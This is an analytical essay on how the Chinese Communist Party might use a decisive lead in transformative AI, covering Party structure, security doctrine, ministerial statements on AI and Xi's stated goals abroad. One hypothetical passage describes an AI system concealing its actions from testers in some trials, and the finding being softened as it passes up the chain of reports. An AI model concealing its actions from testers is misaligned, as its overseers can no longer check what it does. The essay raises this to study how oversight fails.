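# The Chinese Communist Party as a Controller of Transformative AI

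## The question and how the Party governs China

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) has ruled mainland China since 1949 and has about 100 million members. China is a party-state, in which Party bodies direct the government, the courts, the army and the large firms. The Party modelled its internal organisation on Lenin's Bolsheviks, and political scientists still call it Leninist, meaning a ruling party in which lower bodies must obey higher ones and nobody may organise an opposition. Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. Over the past decade its leaders have made artificial intelligence a national priority, and Chinese companies now build some of the strongest AI systems in the world. If AI gave the Party a lead that nobody could contest, and the AI did what the Party wanted, how would the Party use that lead, inside China and outside?

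The question depends on two conditions, the first of which concerns power. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence, a stronger notion, is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Chinese officials and companies also use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with the range of a human mind. Any of these might give its owner a decisive advantage, a lead in power so large that no rival at home or abroad can resist. Rulers with such a lead could try to keep themselves in power or their values in force for a very long time, an outcome that writers on AI call lock-in.

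The other condition is obedience. An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what its controller intends, and the controller is the person or body whose instructions the system ultimately follows. Some writers reserve "aligned" for AI with good values, but the narrower meaning is more useful here because it separates the engineering from the politics. A system would be equally well aligned whether a hospital used it to find tumours or a secret police force used it to find dissidents.

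Alignment research aims to prevent loss of control, in which AI acts against its controllers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Chinese officials plan for this. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, oversaw a September 2024 safety framework that raised the possibility of future AI copying itself, acquiring outside resources and seeking power. A year later the CAC released an expanded version that added preventing loss of control as a principle. Officials also use the phrase more loosely. Their May 2026 guidelines for AI agents list "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and ordinary system flaws. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", which is compatible with AI that answers to a parliament or to one man.

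A commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, separated the question of whether a country's laboratories can produce an aligned superintelligence from the question of what its leaders would do with one. Even if China solved the engineering problem completely, the political one would remain. To begin answering it, one has to know who in China would give the AI its instructions.

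### The Party's machinery

The Party's organising rule is democratic centralism, set out in Article 10 of its constitution, last revised at its 2022 congress (Communist Party of China, 2023). Under this rule, members defer to the organisation, the minority to the majority, lower bodies to higher ones, and everyone to the National Congress and the Central Committee. Members may argue inside Party meetings until a decision is made, and then they must carry it out. A lower body that finds an order unsuitable may ask for a change and may take the matter one level higher, but if its superiors uphold the order, it must comply and not disagree publicly.

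Formally, authority in the Party comes from the bottom up. About 2,300 delegates meet every five years as the National Congress and elect the Central Committee, which had 205 full members in 2022. The Central Committee meets at least once a year, usually for a few days. It elects the Politburo (24 people in 2022), the general secretary, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, which has had seven members, all men, since 2012. Only the Central Committee may decide major national policy. But the Politburo and the Standing Committee exercise its powers between sessions, so for about 51 weeks of the year, a group of two dozen people, or of seven, acts as the Central Committee.

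Appointments are made from the top down. The Party manages the career of every official of any importance, usually called a cadre, through its Organization Department. The department keeps the files, vets candidates and recommends people for several thousand senior posts, including ministers, provincial leaders and the heads of the biggest state firms. Organization departments in the provinces and counties do the same for lower posts. The Party's rules provide for secret ballots, but they also let a higher committee approve or reject the local secretaries whom a lower committee has elected, and transfer or appoint local leaders between congresses. An ambitious city official therefore has to please superiors, who have far more power over promotions than residents do.

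Officials face the threat of discipline inspection. The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection and its local branches investigate corruption and disloyalty, hear complaints, and station teams inside ministries and state-owned enterprises. Xi has used them to remove many senior people, but their independence is limited. Under Article 46, inspectors can open a case against a member of the standing committee at their own level only after their superiors have checked the facts and the Party committee at that level has then approved. The Central Commission itself works under the leadership of the Central Committee, and no inspector ranks above it.

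The Party also has organisations inside companies. Any enterprise with three or more full Party members must form a Party body. In a state-owned firm, the leading Party group discusses and decides major issues. In a private firm, the Party body has the lighter formal task of carrying out Party policy and guiding and overseeing the firm's compliance with the law.

The army belongs to the Party, and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands it. The constitution prescribes collective decisions by majority vote elsewhere, but the chairman of this commission "assumes overall responsibility" for its work and so can issue a military order without the support of a majority of colleagues.

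China's leaders steer whole fields of policy through central commissions, small Party bodies that sit above the ministries. Xi set up the cyberspace commission as a "leading group" in 2014 and upgraded it in 2018, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. The CAC serves as its office. In 2023 the Party put a Central Science and Technology Commission over the science ministry. The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) argues that such changes let Xi centralise control through an opaque apparatus and adjust policy quickly. Xi does not chair every commission himself. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, reportedly took over the cyberspace commission in 2023, and Ding Xuexiang chairs the science commission. Both sit on the Standing Committee.

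The Party constitution can be read as supporting either collective or one-man leadership. Article 10 forbids personality cults, and under Article 17 no leader may decide arbitrarily or stand above his Party organisation. But Article 3 obliges every member to uphold "Comrade Xi Jinping's core position". How far the Party's rules bind the leader therefore has to be judged from how Xi has behaved.

### One decision, from the laboratory to the top

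Suppose a private company in Hangzhou has trained a system that can run cyber operations better than any human team and can do most of the work of designing its successor. Should the company deploy it?

The firm's Party committee would hear about the system early, since its members work there. Then the company would have to go to the CAC. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a map of the Chinese AI bureaucracy, describes mandatory registration and pre-deployment testing. For most of the past five years, the CAC's testers looked mainly at political content, checking whether a model would produce text that evaded China's existing censorship. In roughly the last two years, they have turned to cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of human control. Institutes under the industry ministry do much of the technical work, and the Ministry of State Security takes part in testing for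 cyber vulnerabilities. The Hangzhou system might therefore pass every test of political content and still alarm State Security officials.

At that point the matter would be too big for a regulator. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, would probably try to coordinate the ministries. The leadership gave it that job after ChatGPT appeared but never announced it, and Sheehan cannot establish how, or how well, the coordination works. The science ministry would advise on where the technology was heading. These bodies report upward separately. The CAC reports to Cai Qi, the science ministry to Ding Xuexiang, and the planning agency, through Vice Premier He Lifeng, to an economic commission that Xi chairs. If the generals wanted the system, their request would go to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs.

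The formal decision would fall to the Politburo or its Standing Committee. Under Article 17 they should vote, and should postpone a closely divided question for more study except in an emergency. Xi convenes the meetings and has been consolidating power for more than a decade, so his opinion would very likely settle the matter. A discovery of this size might also bypass the usual channels, with the founder calling someone in Beijing and orders coming down the same night. Sheehan calls parts of his own map informed speculation because outsiders can see little of the rivalries inside the system, and an unprecedented decision would be even harder to predict.

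Now suppose that in one trial out of fifty, the system concealed from its testers what it had done. A junior engineer notices and writes it up. Her manager, who has promised a launch by the Party congress, calls it an anomaly. The company's report mentions "minor issues, since addressed". An official at the regulator, whose chief has already praised the project, leaves that sentence out. Nobody has told an outright lie, but the leaders approve a system they would have stopped if they had known about the concealment.

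This is the information problem, in which subordinates tend to hide bad news from rulers who can punish them. If a warning must pass through five people, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it arrives intact about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Leaders who hear nothing then cannot easily tell whether all is well or a warning was lost on the way. Every large organisation has this problem, including American AI companies. It is worse in a Leninist party because the person who receives the bad news also controls the sender's career, and because other channels for bad news, such as a free press, an opposition or an independent court, are closed or weak. The Party knows about the problem. Its constitution requires officials to be truthful and gives members the right to complain all the way up to the Central Committee, and part of its inspectors' job is to check for themselves.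 Powerful AI could also help by reading millions of raw records that no minister has time for, though anything people had falsified at the source would still distort its findings.

### Where Chinese AI stands

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the leadership wants AI of this kind. He cites two Politburo study sessions, one in October 2018, where Xi called for "disruptive" breakthroughs, and one in April 2025, where Xi urged his colleagues to seize the initiative and win the advantage. Johnson also cites local programmes that name AGI outright, beginning with a Beijing research institute founded in 2020. The local evidence is solid, but the inference about Xi is weaker, since Johnson concedes that the 2018 speech did not use the term and describes the 2025 session as a "tacit" endorsement. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes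 a system in which the state supplies energy, computing sites, protected demand for domestic chips and trained people, and firms, provinces and cities compete with one another using that support. On that account the Party has not yet centralised its AI effort, though that could change once a system looked decisive.

In late 2026 China trails the United States in AI. Its strength lies in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, called the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 the largest open-source model in the world. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance gap with the best American models at around 3 percent, a record low. In November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*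 (Ahmed, 2026) described a lag that could reach nine months. Both figures can be right, because a difference of a few points on a test may represent months of work. The gap in computing capacity is far wider. Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units on satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, for *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They estimated that the site has as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest site in the world, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Some of China's progress may also depend on American models. US agencies have accused six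 Chinese companies of training on them, although analysts cited in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) see other explanations too.

How much of its AI capability China borrows matters more than how many months it trails. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through means such as copied model outputs and smuggled chips. A laboratory can catch up with the leader by copying it, but cannot overtake it that way. To gain a decisive advantage, China would therefore need an American slowdown, a theft of the best models, a breakthrough that needs little computing power, or a contest decided by factories and robots. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race* gives China better odds in that last case but expects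 a less permanent victory. It is also possible that nobody gains a decisive advantage. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that the race is too close for either side to break away. That argument holds as long as progress stays gradual. If AI systems start to speed up their own development sharply, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one.

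### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed a ruling party with a decisive advantage, so all the evidence is indirect. It comes from the Party's doctrine and stated goals, the way it chooses and removes its leaders, its record since 1949, and its current use of AI to govern. That record includes both the fastest large reduction of poverty in history and the deadliest famine. Researchers have also run field experiments on Chinese officials and surveyed Chinese citizens. A small literature of essays and forum debates tries to reason from this evidence to a future in which the Party is unrivalled.

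Every item has the same difficulty, which is that the Party has always acted under limits. It has needed workers to produce and pay taxes, soldiers who would obey an order to fire, millions of officials to carry out its policies, and foreign customers and suppliers, and it has faced other states with nuclear weapons. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the workers, soldiers and officials, and a decisive advantage would by definition remove the limits imposed by foreign rivals. A commenter under *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI* pointed out, about democracies, that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain the same advantage over everyone else in its own country. In China, "everyone else" could include the rest of the Party.

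Removing the limits on a ruler would not necessarily make the ruler harsher. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* (OscarD, 2025), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that leaders who could not be overthrown would have less reason to police speech, but concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed even when firmly entrenched. Past restraint is also ambiguous, because a government that feared a revolt and one that cared about its people would leave similar records. The best evidence for distinguishing these motives comes from periods when the limits were already weak, such as Mao's control over the villages in the late 1950s or the expansion of police powers in Xinjiang after 2016.

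## The Party's security doctrine puts its own rule first

The Party's security doctrine sets out what the Party intends to protect and in what order. Xi introduced it in April 2014 at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new Party body that he chairs. Zhang's *Xi outlines new strategy to protect nation* (2014) reports that Xi told the members China had never faced a more complicated situation, at home or abroad. His response was the comprehensive national security concept (some official translations have "holistic"), which treats security as one connected field that includes the army, the economy and culture. Near the start of the official English text, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), Xi says the Party should make national security its top priority "to secure its leadership role" and to unite the country in building Chinese socialism.

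Xi also ranked the parts. According to Our China Story's *"A Holistic Approach to National Security" was proposed*, the security of the people is the goal, political security is the foundation and economic security is the basis. Military, cultural and social security come next, and international security is a support. Political security is the Party's term for the safety of its own rule and of the socialist system.

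The doctrine's goal, the people's security, can conflict with its foundation, political security. Chinese officials see no such conflict. They hold that the people are safe only while the Party rules, and they point to the warlords, the Japanese invasion and the civil war of the decades before 1949. But suppose families living beside a chemical plant want to publicise a cluster of cancers and join with families near similar plants in other provinces. Their safety is a reason to let them, but the Party has always regarded a network of protesters across several provinces as a danger to its rule. An official who treats political security as the foundation will break up the network first, and may then clean up the plant.

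In *Framing China's National Security* (Shen, 2014), Shen Dingli, a Chinese scholar of international relations, took Xi to mean that political security was the core and that the most substantial challenges would come from inside China for decades. Many people had expected the new commission to deal mostly with foreign affairs, but Shen disagreed within days.

### How the law defines security

The legislature put the doctrine into law on 1 July 2015 with the National Security Law. Article 2 defines national security as a condition in which certain interests are relatively free from internal and external danger, and the ability to maintain that condition. The first interest listed is *zhengquan*, which China Justice Observer (2015) translates as "regime", I-CONnect's *The Metastasis of "National Security" in China* as the state's "power to govern", and a Hong Kong government education website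 as "state power". Sovereignty, unity, territory, the people's welfare, sustainable development and "other major interests of the state" follow. Article 1 is more specific than "state power", which could refer to any government's authority. In DigiChina's translation, *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), the law's aims include defending the "people's democratic dictatorship regime" and the socialist system, both of which are listed before the people's fundamental interests.

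No government could prove that it had met this definition. The phrase "other major interests" has no limit, and the ability to stay safe concerns the future, so a quiet year is not evidence of security.

The list of security fields has also grown, from the 11 Xi named in 2014 to 20 on the current official list, according to The Standard's *The Holistic View of National Security*. The original 11 included politics, territory, the economy, culture and nuclear materials. The additions include finance, food, data, the deep sea, the polar regions and AI.

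An official can connect almost any of these fields to the Party's survival in a few steps. Falling house prices, for example, anger savers, who protest, and protests that spread could threaten the government. In December 2023 the Ministry of State Security treated even gloomy talk about the economy as a security matter, describing it as part of an attack on China's socialist system. Article 23 of the law covers culture and requires the state to keep the leading role in ideology. Article 25 requires core network technology to be "secure and controllable" and also orders the punishment of people who spread harmful information online. An official textbook on Xi's thinking about the internet, *习近平总书记关于网络强国的重要思想概论* (translated by CSIS), quotes him as saying that cybersecurity affects politics, the economy, culture, society and the military. In June 2026 an essay in the Party's main newspaper,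 People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), described AI as a key variable in national security that was redrawing its boundaries.

Critics objected to this breadth from the start. A Chinese commentary that Human Rights in China translated as *China's National Security Law* (2015) called national security too subjective and elusive for any legislature to define exactly. Rajan (2015), in *Making Sense of China's New National Security Law*, connected the law with a wave of arrests that began the following week. Within days, police had detained or questioned at least 146 lawyers, activists and relatives. The timing suggests a link, but the authorities did not need the new law, since prosecutors charged the leading lawyers under subversion articles that had been in the criminal code since 1997.

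### The fear behind the doctrine

In the spring of 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square, and as many as a million people marched in Beijing. Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary, would not support martial law, and General Xu Qinxian, who commanded an army group near Beijing, refused to lead his troops into the capital. Deng Xiaoping, who held the real power, removed Zhao and ordered the army to clear the city. Xu's troops went in under a new commander and did much of the killing. The army as a whole killed at least several hundred people and by some estimates several thousand. On 9 June Deng told the commanders that the storm was bound to come, because of the international climate and China's own. Chinese officials still tend to explain unrest this way, as a grievance at home that enemies abroad encourage and exploit.

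The Soviet Union broke up two and a half years later. In January 2013, soon after becoming leader, Xi told the new members of the Central Committee that ideology was mostly to blame. He said critics had been allowed to reject Soviet history, then Lenin, then Stalin, until Party organisations hardly functioned and the army no longer answered to the Party. In an internal speech a month earlier, which later leaked, he complained that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist. Party researchers who spent years on the Soviet case had also blamed a stagnant economy, the arms race and nationalism in the republics, but Xi emphasised the causes that censors, inspectors and political officers can address.

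When the Soviet party fell, it still had roughly 15 million members, a huge secret police and tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, and no foreign army had invaded. A leader who accepts Xi's account would conclude that military superiority does not protect a ruling party whose own members lose faith. He would want AI that wins wars, but he might give higher priority to AI that monitors officers, officials and history teachers. In a 2018 speech to the commission, published by China Daily as *Ensure Absolute Party Leadership over National Security* (2021), Xi explicitly asked for a "loyal and reliable" security force that upheld the authority of the Central Committee.

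Document No. 9 shows how far the fear of ideas extends. The Central Committee's General Office sent this confidential circular to officials in April 2013 and warned them against seven kinds of opinion:

- Western constitutional democracy, including competing parties, independent courts and an army that belongs to the nation
- "universal values", the belief that freedom and human rights apply to everyone in the same way
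- civil society, meaning groups that organise outside the Party's control
- neoliberalism, or support for full privatisation and free markets
- the Western idea of journalism, in which the press is independent of the Party
- "historical nihilism", the Party's name for accounts of the past that discredit its record or Mao
- doubts about the reforms, or about whether China is still socialist

Some of these would plainly threaten the Party, since competitive elections could remove it and an army that belonged to the nation might refuse to save it. The others are harder to explain as defence against an enemy. Historians who count the dead of the Mao years have no armed force behind them, and the last item covers both liberals who want faster reform and Maoists who think the Party has become too capitalist. The drafters nevertheless blamed much of the trouble on "Western anti-China forces" and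 their allies at home. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a journalist then aged 71, to seven years in prison for passing the circular to a publisher abroad, which an appeal court reduced to five.

### Chen Yixin's article on AI

The Party has since applied this thinking to AI in some detail. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article in the magazine of the CAC, the internet regulator. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and much of the secret police. A Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), called the article one of Beijing's clearest accounts of AI's dangers.

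Chen supports developing AI. His article, which Caixin reprinted as *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), begins with Xi's instruction to keep a firm hold on the initiative in both developing and governing AI. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he then relays official guidance, including that China must treat AI as a strategic industry and mobilise national resources for it, and that the final purpose of innovation is to give people the better life they want.

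Chen then listed six risks, starting with political security, which the finance site 金融界 set out in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). More than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026, and Chen warned that "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives were using deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He called this public-opinion warfare and cognitive warfare, and a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security. The danger he describes is largely that propaganda has become cheaper, since one person with a subscription can now produce what once took a room full of writers. But Chen did not distinguish between a foreign intelligence service that invents a bank run and a Chinese citizen who uses a chatbot to write about a real one, and "people with ulterior motives" could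 cover both.

His second risk is cyberattack. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI could now find software flaws in bulk and link them into complete attacks. The third is espionage, including through Chinese users who paste sensitive material into foreign chatbots and through popular open-source agents that outsiders can take over. For the fourth, he complained that some countries use national security to justify restricting exports and monopolising standards. The fifth covers problems that also concern EU regulators: opaque algorithms, bias, misuse of personal data, and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The last is war. Chen cited the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a leading one.

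An earlier article from the same ministry seems to have had a different emphasis. *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary of the article by the law firm Akin Gump, lists data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks, and groups the rest under "other". Generated text and video improved greatly over the next three years, which may entirely explain the change in emphasis.

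Chen's proposed remedies are mostly conventional. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asked for closer coordination between departments, stricter security reviews, more research on chips and basic software, and faster work on AI-specific laws. He also wanted a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. Such a platform could be used to detect malicious code, political rumours or both, and given the order of his six risks, it would likely cover the rumours.

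Martin noted in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) that Chen did not discuss China's own offensive use of AI in cyber operations. Chen also did not mention the calls to slow down that the heads of American laboratories were making that same week. His six risks include neither an AI system that escapes its controllers nor an official or faction that turns AI against the public or the rest of the Party. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, concludes that the Party worries above all about losing its grip on the political process. That is a fair description of Chen's article, but his job as minister of state security is to worry about enemies, and other parts of the state have other concerns. The day after the article appeared, the CAC published a new version of its AI safety framework, which, Martin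 reports, lists loss of control as a core risk.

### Ordinary defence, or control without limit

A defender of the doctrine would say that all states protect their political order. Germany's constitutional court can ban parties that try to abolish democracy, and American governments have treated computer chips, foreign-owned apps and election rumours as matters of national security. *Xi's Speech A Rallying-Call For National Security*, an April 2014 essay in China-US Focus, called the new commission a logical response to changed conditions at home and abroad. *Chinese law broadens national security to include internet, space, domestic 'threats'* reports that Zheng Shuna, an official of the legislature, defended the 2015 law by telling reporters that China was under "dual pressures", because it had to protect its sovereignty from outsiders and its political and social stability from dangers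 within. Some of the outside pressure is real. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and foreign agencies recruit Chinese officials.

Unlike the German court, which protects a system in which the governing party can lose the next election, the Chinese doctrine protects the governing party itself. Since 2018, the state constitution has called the Party's leadership the defining feature of Chinese socialism. Under this doctrine, even a small, peaceful campaign to vote the Party out is by definition a security threat.

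Xi's 2014 speech gives a further reason to think that control might never be enough for the Party. He said that staying alert to danger in times of peace is one of the Party's basic principles. Most armies would accept that principle, but applied to ideas, it means that calm doesn't show the Party is safe, since critics may only be waiting. The Soviet party also looked secure until a few years before it fell.

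If the Party's security doctrine is defensive, a decisive advantage would make much of it pointless. Censors would have less to do, the courts could release people convicted of subversion, and schools might eventually teach what happened in 1989. But if the doctrine has no natural limit, officials would keep the controls and find new dangers to justify them, perhaps in private conversations or in the opinions of AI systems.

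The record so far gives some support to the more pessimistic prediction. The list of security fields nearly doubled while China grew much richer and better armed, and the Party applied the doctrine most harshly, in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, in the same years. But American pressure also rose over that period, so a purely defensive government might have lengthened the list too. The censorship of 1989 is better evidence, because it remains almost complete even though most of the leaders responsible for the crackdown are dead and no foreign power could do much with the facts.

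Leaders have a reason to keep a form of control as long as the risk it removes seems to them to outweigh its cost. A decisive advantage would reduce the risk, which is why some writers expect a secure ruler to repress less. But capable AI would also reduce the cost, because software could read the messages and watch the cameras that now occupy many censors and police. If the risk fell to a hundredth of what it is now and the cost to a thousandth, a leader who cared only about staying in power would have more reason to control people than he has today.

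Published doctrine is good evidence of how the Party-state will act while the current system lasts. Officials learn from it which failures will end their careers, ministries use it to ask for money, and the people who write instructions for a powerful Chinese AI would probably start from the same ranking. But it is poor evidence of what anyone privately believes, because no Chinese minister could publish an article that put political security second. It has also been a poor guide when conditions change. In August 1977 the Party reaffirmed class struggle as its central task, and by the end of 1978 Deng and his allies had replaced it with economic development. In Moscow, Mikhail Gorbachev praised Leonid Brezhnev in public for years and rose through the Soviet party as a loyal official, but after becoming its leader he began to dismantle the controls that had kept it in power.

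## What the Party says it wants for China and the world

The Party has goals beyond protecting its own rule. Its leaders most often mention national rejuvenation, which means restoring China to wealth, unity and leading rank. In the Party's telling, China lost all three after 1839, when Britain attacked the Qing empire to force open its ports. A "century of humiliation" followed, in which foreign powers took territory and Japan occupied much of the country. The Party says that it ended the humiliation in 1949 and that only it can complete the recovery.

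Xi set the timetable at the Party's 2017 congress. By 2035 China should have "basically" achieved socialist modernisation. Officials have since said this means reaching the income per person of a moderately developed country, having a modern army and being self-reliant in major technologies. By the middle of the century, around the People's Republic's hundredth anniversary in 2049, China should be a "great modern socialist country". In the official English version of Xi's report, it will by then also be "a global leader" in national strength and influence. The Chinese phrase could also mean one leading country among several, and scholars have argued at length over phrases like this one.

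Xi calls unification with Taiwan essential to rejuvenation. Taiwan is an island of 23 million people that elects its own government and that the People's Republic has never ruled. Xi says he would prefer to achieve unification peacefully but refuses to rule out force. He has announced no deadline, though the link with rejuvenation suggests 2049 at the latest. In 2024 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called Taiwan the "core of core issues" (Scobell and He, 2026, *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*).

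Common prosperity is the Party's promise about how wealth will be shared. Mao's government used the phrase in the 1950s, Deng postponed the goal by letting some people get rich first, and Xi revived it in 2021. Xi said it meant prosperity for everyone, but not equal incomes. He wanted substantial progress by 2035 and a "reasonable" gap between rich and poor by mid-century. He also warned against "welfarism", which he blamed for making people idle in parts of Latin America, and said that prosperity had to come from hard work. That rule suits a country that needs its people to work, but it would make little sense in an economy where machines did nearly everything. Xi has not said what would replace it.

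The Party constitution still names communism as the "highest ideal and ultimate goal", and every new member swears to fight for it for life. The constitution doesn't describe communism, but it holds that reaching it requires a highly advanced socialist society, and that China is in a "primary stage" of socialism that will last more than a hundred years. Marx expected people in a communist society to take what they needed from a common abundance, and his followers expected the state to wither away. Chinese leaders could treat all this as remote because China was poor. If AI made most goods and services very cheap, they would lose that excuse, and a Party that still wanted to rule would need another one for putting communism off.

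### The goals abroad

Xi's slogan for the rest of the world is a "community with a shared future for mankind". He has used it since 2013, and it is in both the Party and state constitutions. The slogan means that countries share the same dangers and should therefore cooperate, without forming blocs or trying to convert one another.

Four initiatives explain what the slogan means. The Global Development Initiative (2021) puts growth, health and poverty reduction ahead of political reform. In the Global Security Initiative (2022), Xi asked states to respect one another's sovereignty and "legitimate security concerns" and to give up bloc confrontation. The Global Civilization Initiative (2023) opposes imposing one country's values or political model on another. The Global Governance Initiative (2025) calls for sovereign equality among states and a larger voice for developing countries. In June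 2026 the government restated its programme in a white paper on "more just and equitable" global governance (launch reported in Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

Most governments could endorse most of what the Party says it wants, and many have endorsed parts of it. They disagree when it is applied to specific cases. If sovereignty comes first, then foreign criticism of the camps in Xinjiang is interference. If alliances are relics of the Cold War, the United States should give up dozens of them, while China should give up only its alliance with North Korea, its sole treaty ally.

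### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with the fullest official statement so far of how AI fits these goals. The speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), made four points. In the first, Xi asked for openness, including open-source AI and shared innovation, so that every industry could benefit.

His second point was that AI must be secure, controllable and always under human control, with laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent abuse and loss of control. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and links it to American-led restrictions on technology exports. The complaint could also apply to Beijing, given how broad Xi's own security doctrine is.

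Third, Xi said that AI must not erode the diversity of civilisations and that "humanity's common values" should shape the values of AI. The wording is careful, since Document No. 9 had told officials to reject "universal values". Xi's "common values" also include democracy and freedom, but he lets each country decide what those words mean. Finally, he said that governments should agree on global rules by consensus, with an important role for the United Nations, and should help poorer countries so that AI does not create a "new historical injustice".

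He then said that over five years China would provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, open AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries the use of an AI weather-warning system. These offers are useful but small. If about 130 developing countries shared the places equally, each would get about eight a year.

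China's larger move was to found a world AI organisation, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025 alongside an action plan. Geopolitechs (2025) pointed out that this plan made the UN the main channel for global rules, whereas Washington's plan that week emphasised American leadership. A year later, on the eve of Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among the founders and describes the body as an effort to shape the rules outside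 the UN system. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, nevertheless attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's earlier proposals. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, had signed by the end of July.

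George Chen, a consultant whom Ng and Chan interviewed, saw WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains with countries such as Japan, Britain and India. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the speech. Xi asked for open models, fewer export controls, rules by consensus, and no "solo performance by a single country", all of which would suit a country in second place. He may sincerely believe in these principles, but a Chinese leader whose laboratories were far ahead would gain much less from them, and Xi did not promise in the speech to share the strongest systems in that case.

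### Two readings of the same Party

Scholars disagree about whether Beijing wants to take America's place in the world or mostly wants security at home and recognition of its old claims. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) made the best-known case that Beijing wants to displace America. Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, collected and digitised Party documents, including memoirs and the daily records of senior officials. He would conclude that China had a grand strategy only if he found its ideas in authoritative texts, institutions capable of carrying it out, and state behaviour that fitted it.

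Doshi found three phases in China's strategy. In the first, after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main threat and followed the guideline of "hiding capabilities and biding time". They invested in mines, submarines and anti-ship missiles, and joined Asian organisations partly to slow those organisations down. The second began after the 2008 financial crisis, when Hu Jintao, then the leader, changed the guidance to "actively accomplishing something". China built aircraft carriers and founded its own infrastructure bank. The third followed Brexit and Donald Trump's election in 2016, when Xi began to speak of "great changes unseen in a century". Doshi thinks China now wants to replace the United States as the leading state by 2049. In Asia, that might mean American troops leaving Japan and Korea and Beijing governing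 Taiwan. He also expects "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world.

The timing is the strongest part of his case. If the guidance changed each time the leaders thought America had weakened, some of the earlier modesty was tactical.

Doshi's critics mostly accept the Asian half of his argument. Mastro (2022), in *China's Grand Strategy*, finds it well argued up to 2016 but calls the global claim contestable. Advice to bide one's time does not show what one will do later, and she suspects the leaders wanted to gain power first and decide afterwards how to use it. She also reads China's military build-up as aimed at its own region and thinks Doshi left out Chinese experts who see foreign bases as a burden. Paul (2021), in *What Biden's Top China Theorist Gets Wrong*, adds that Xi's talk of moving toward the centre of the world stage is not a plan to become the only superpower. Any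 government of a large country with American forces all along its coast would probably try to push them back.

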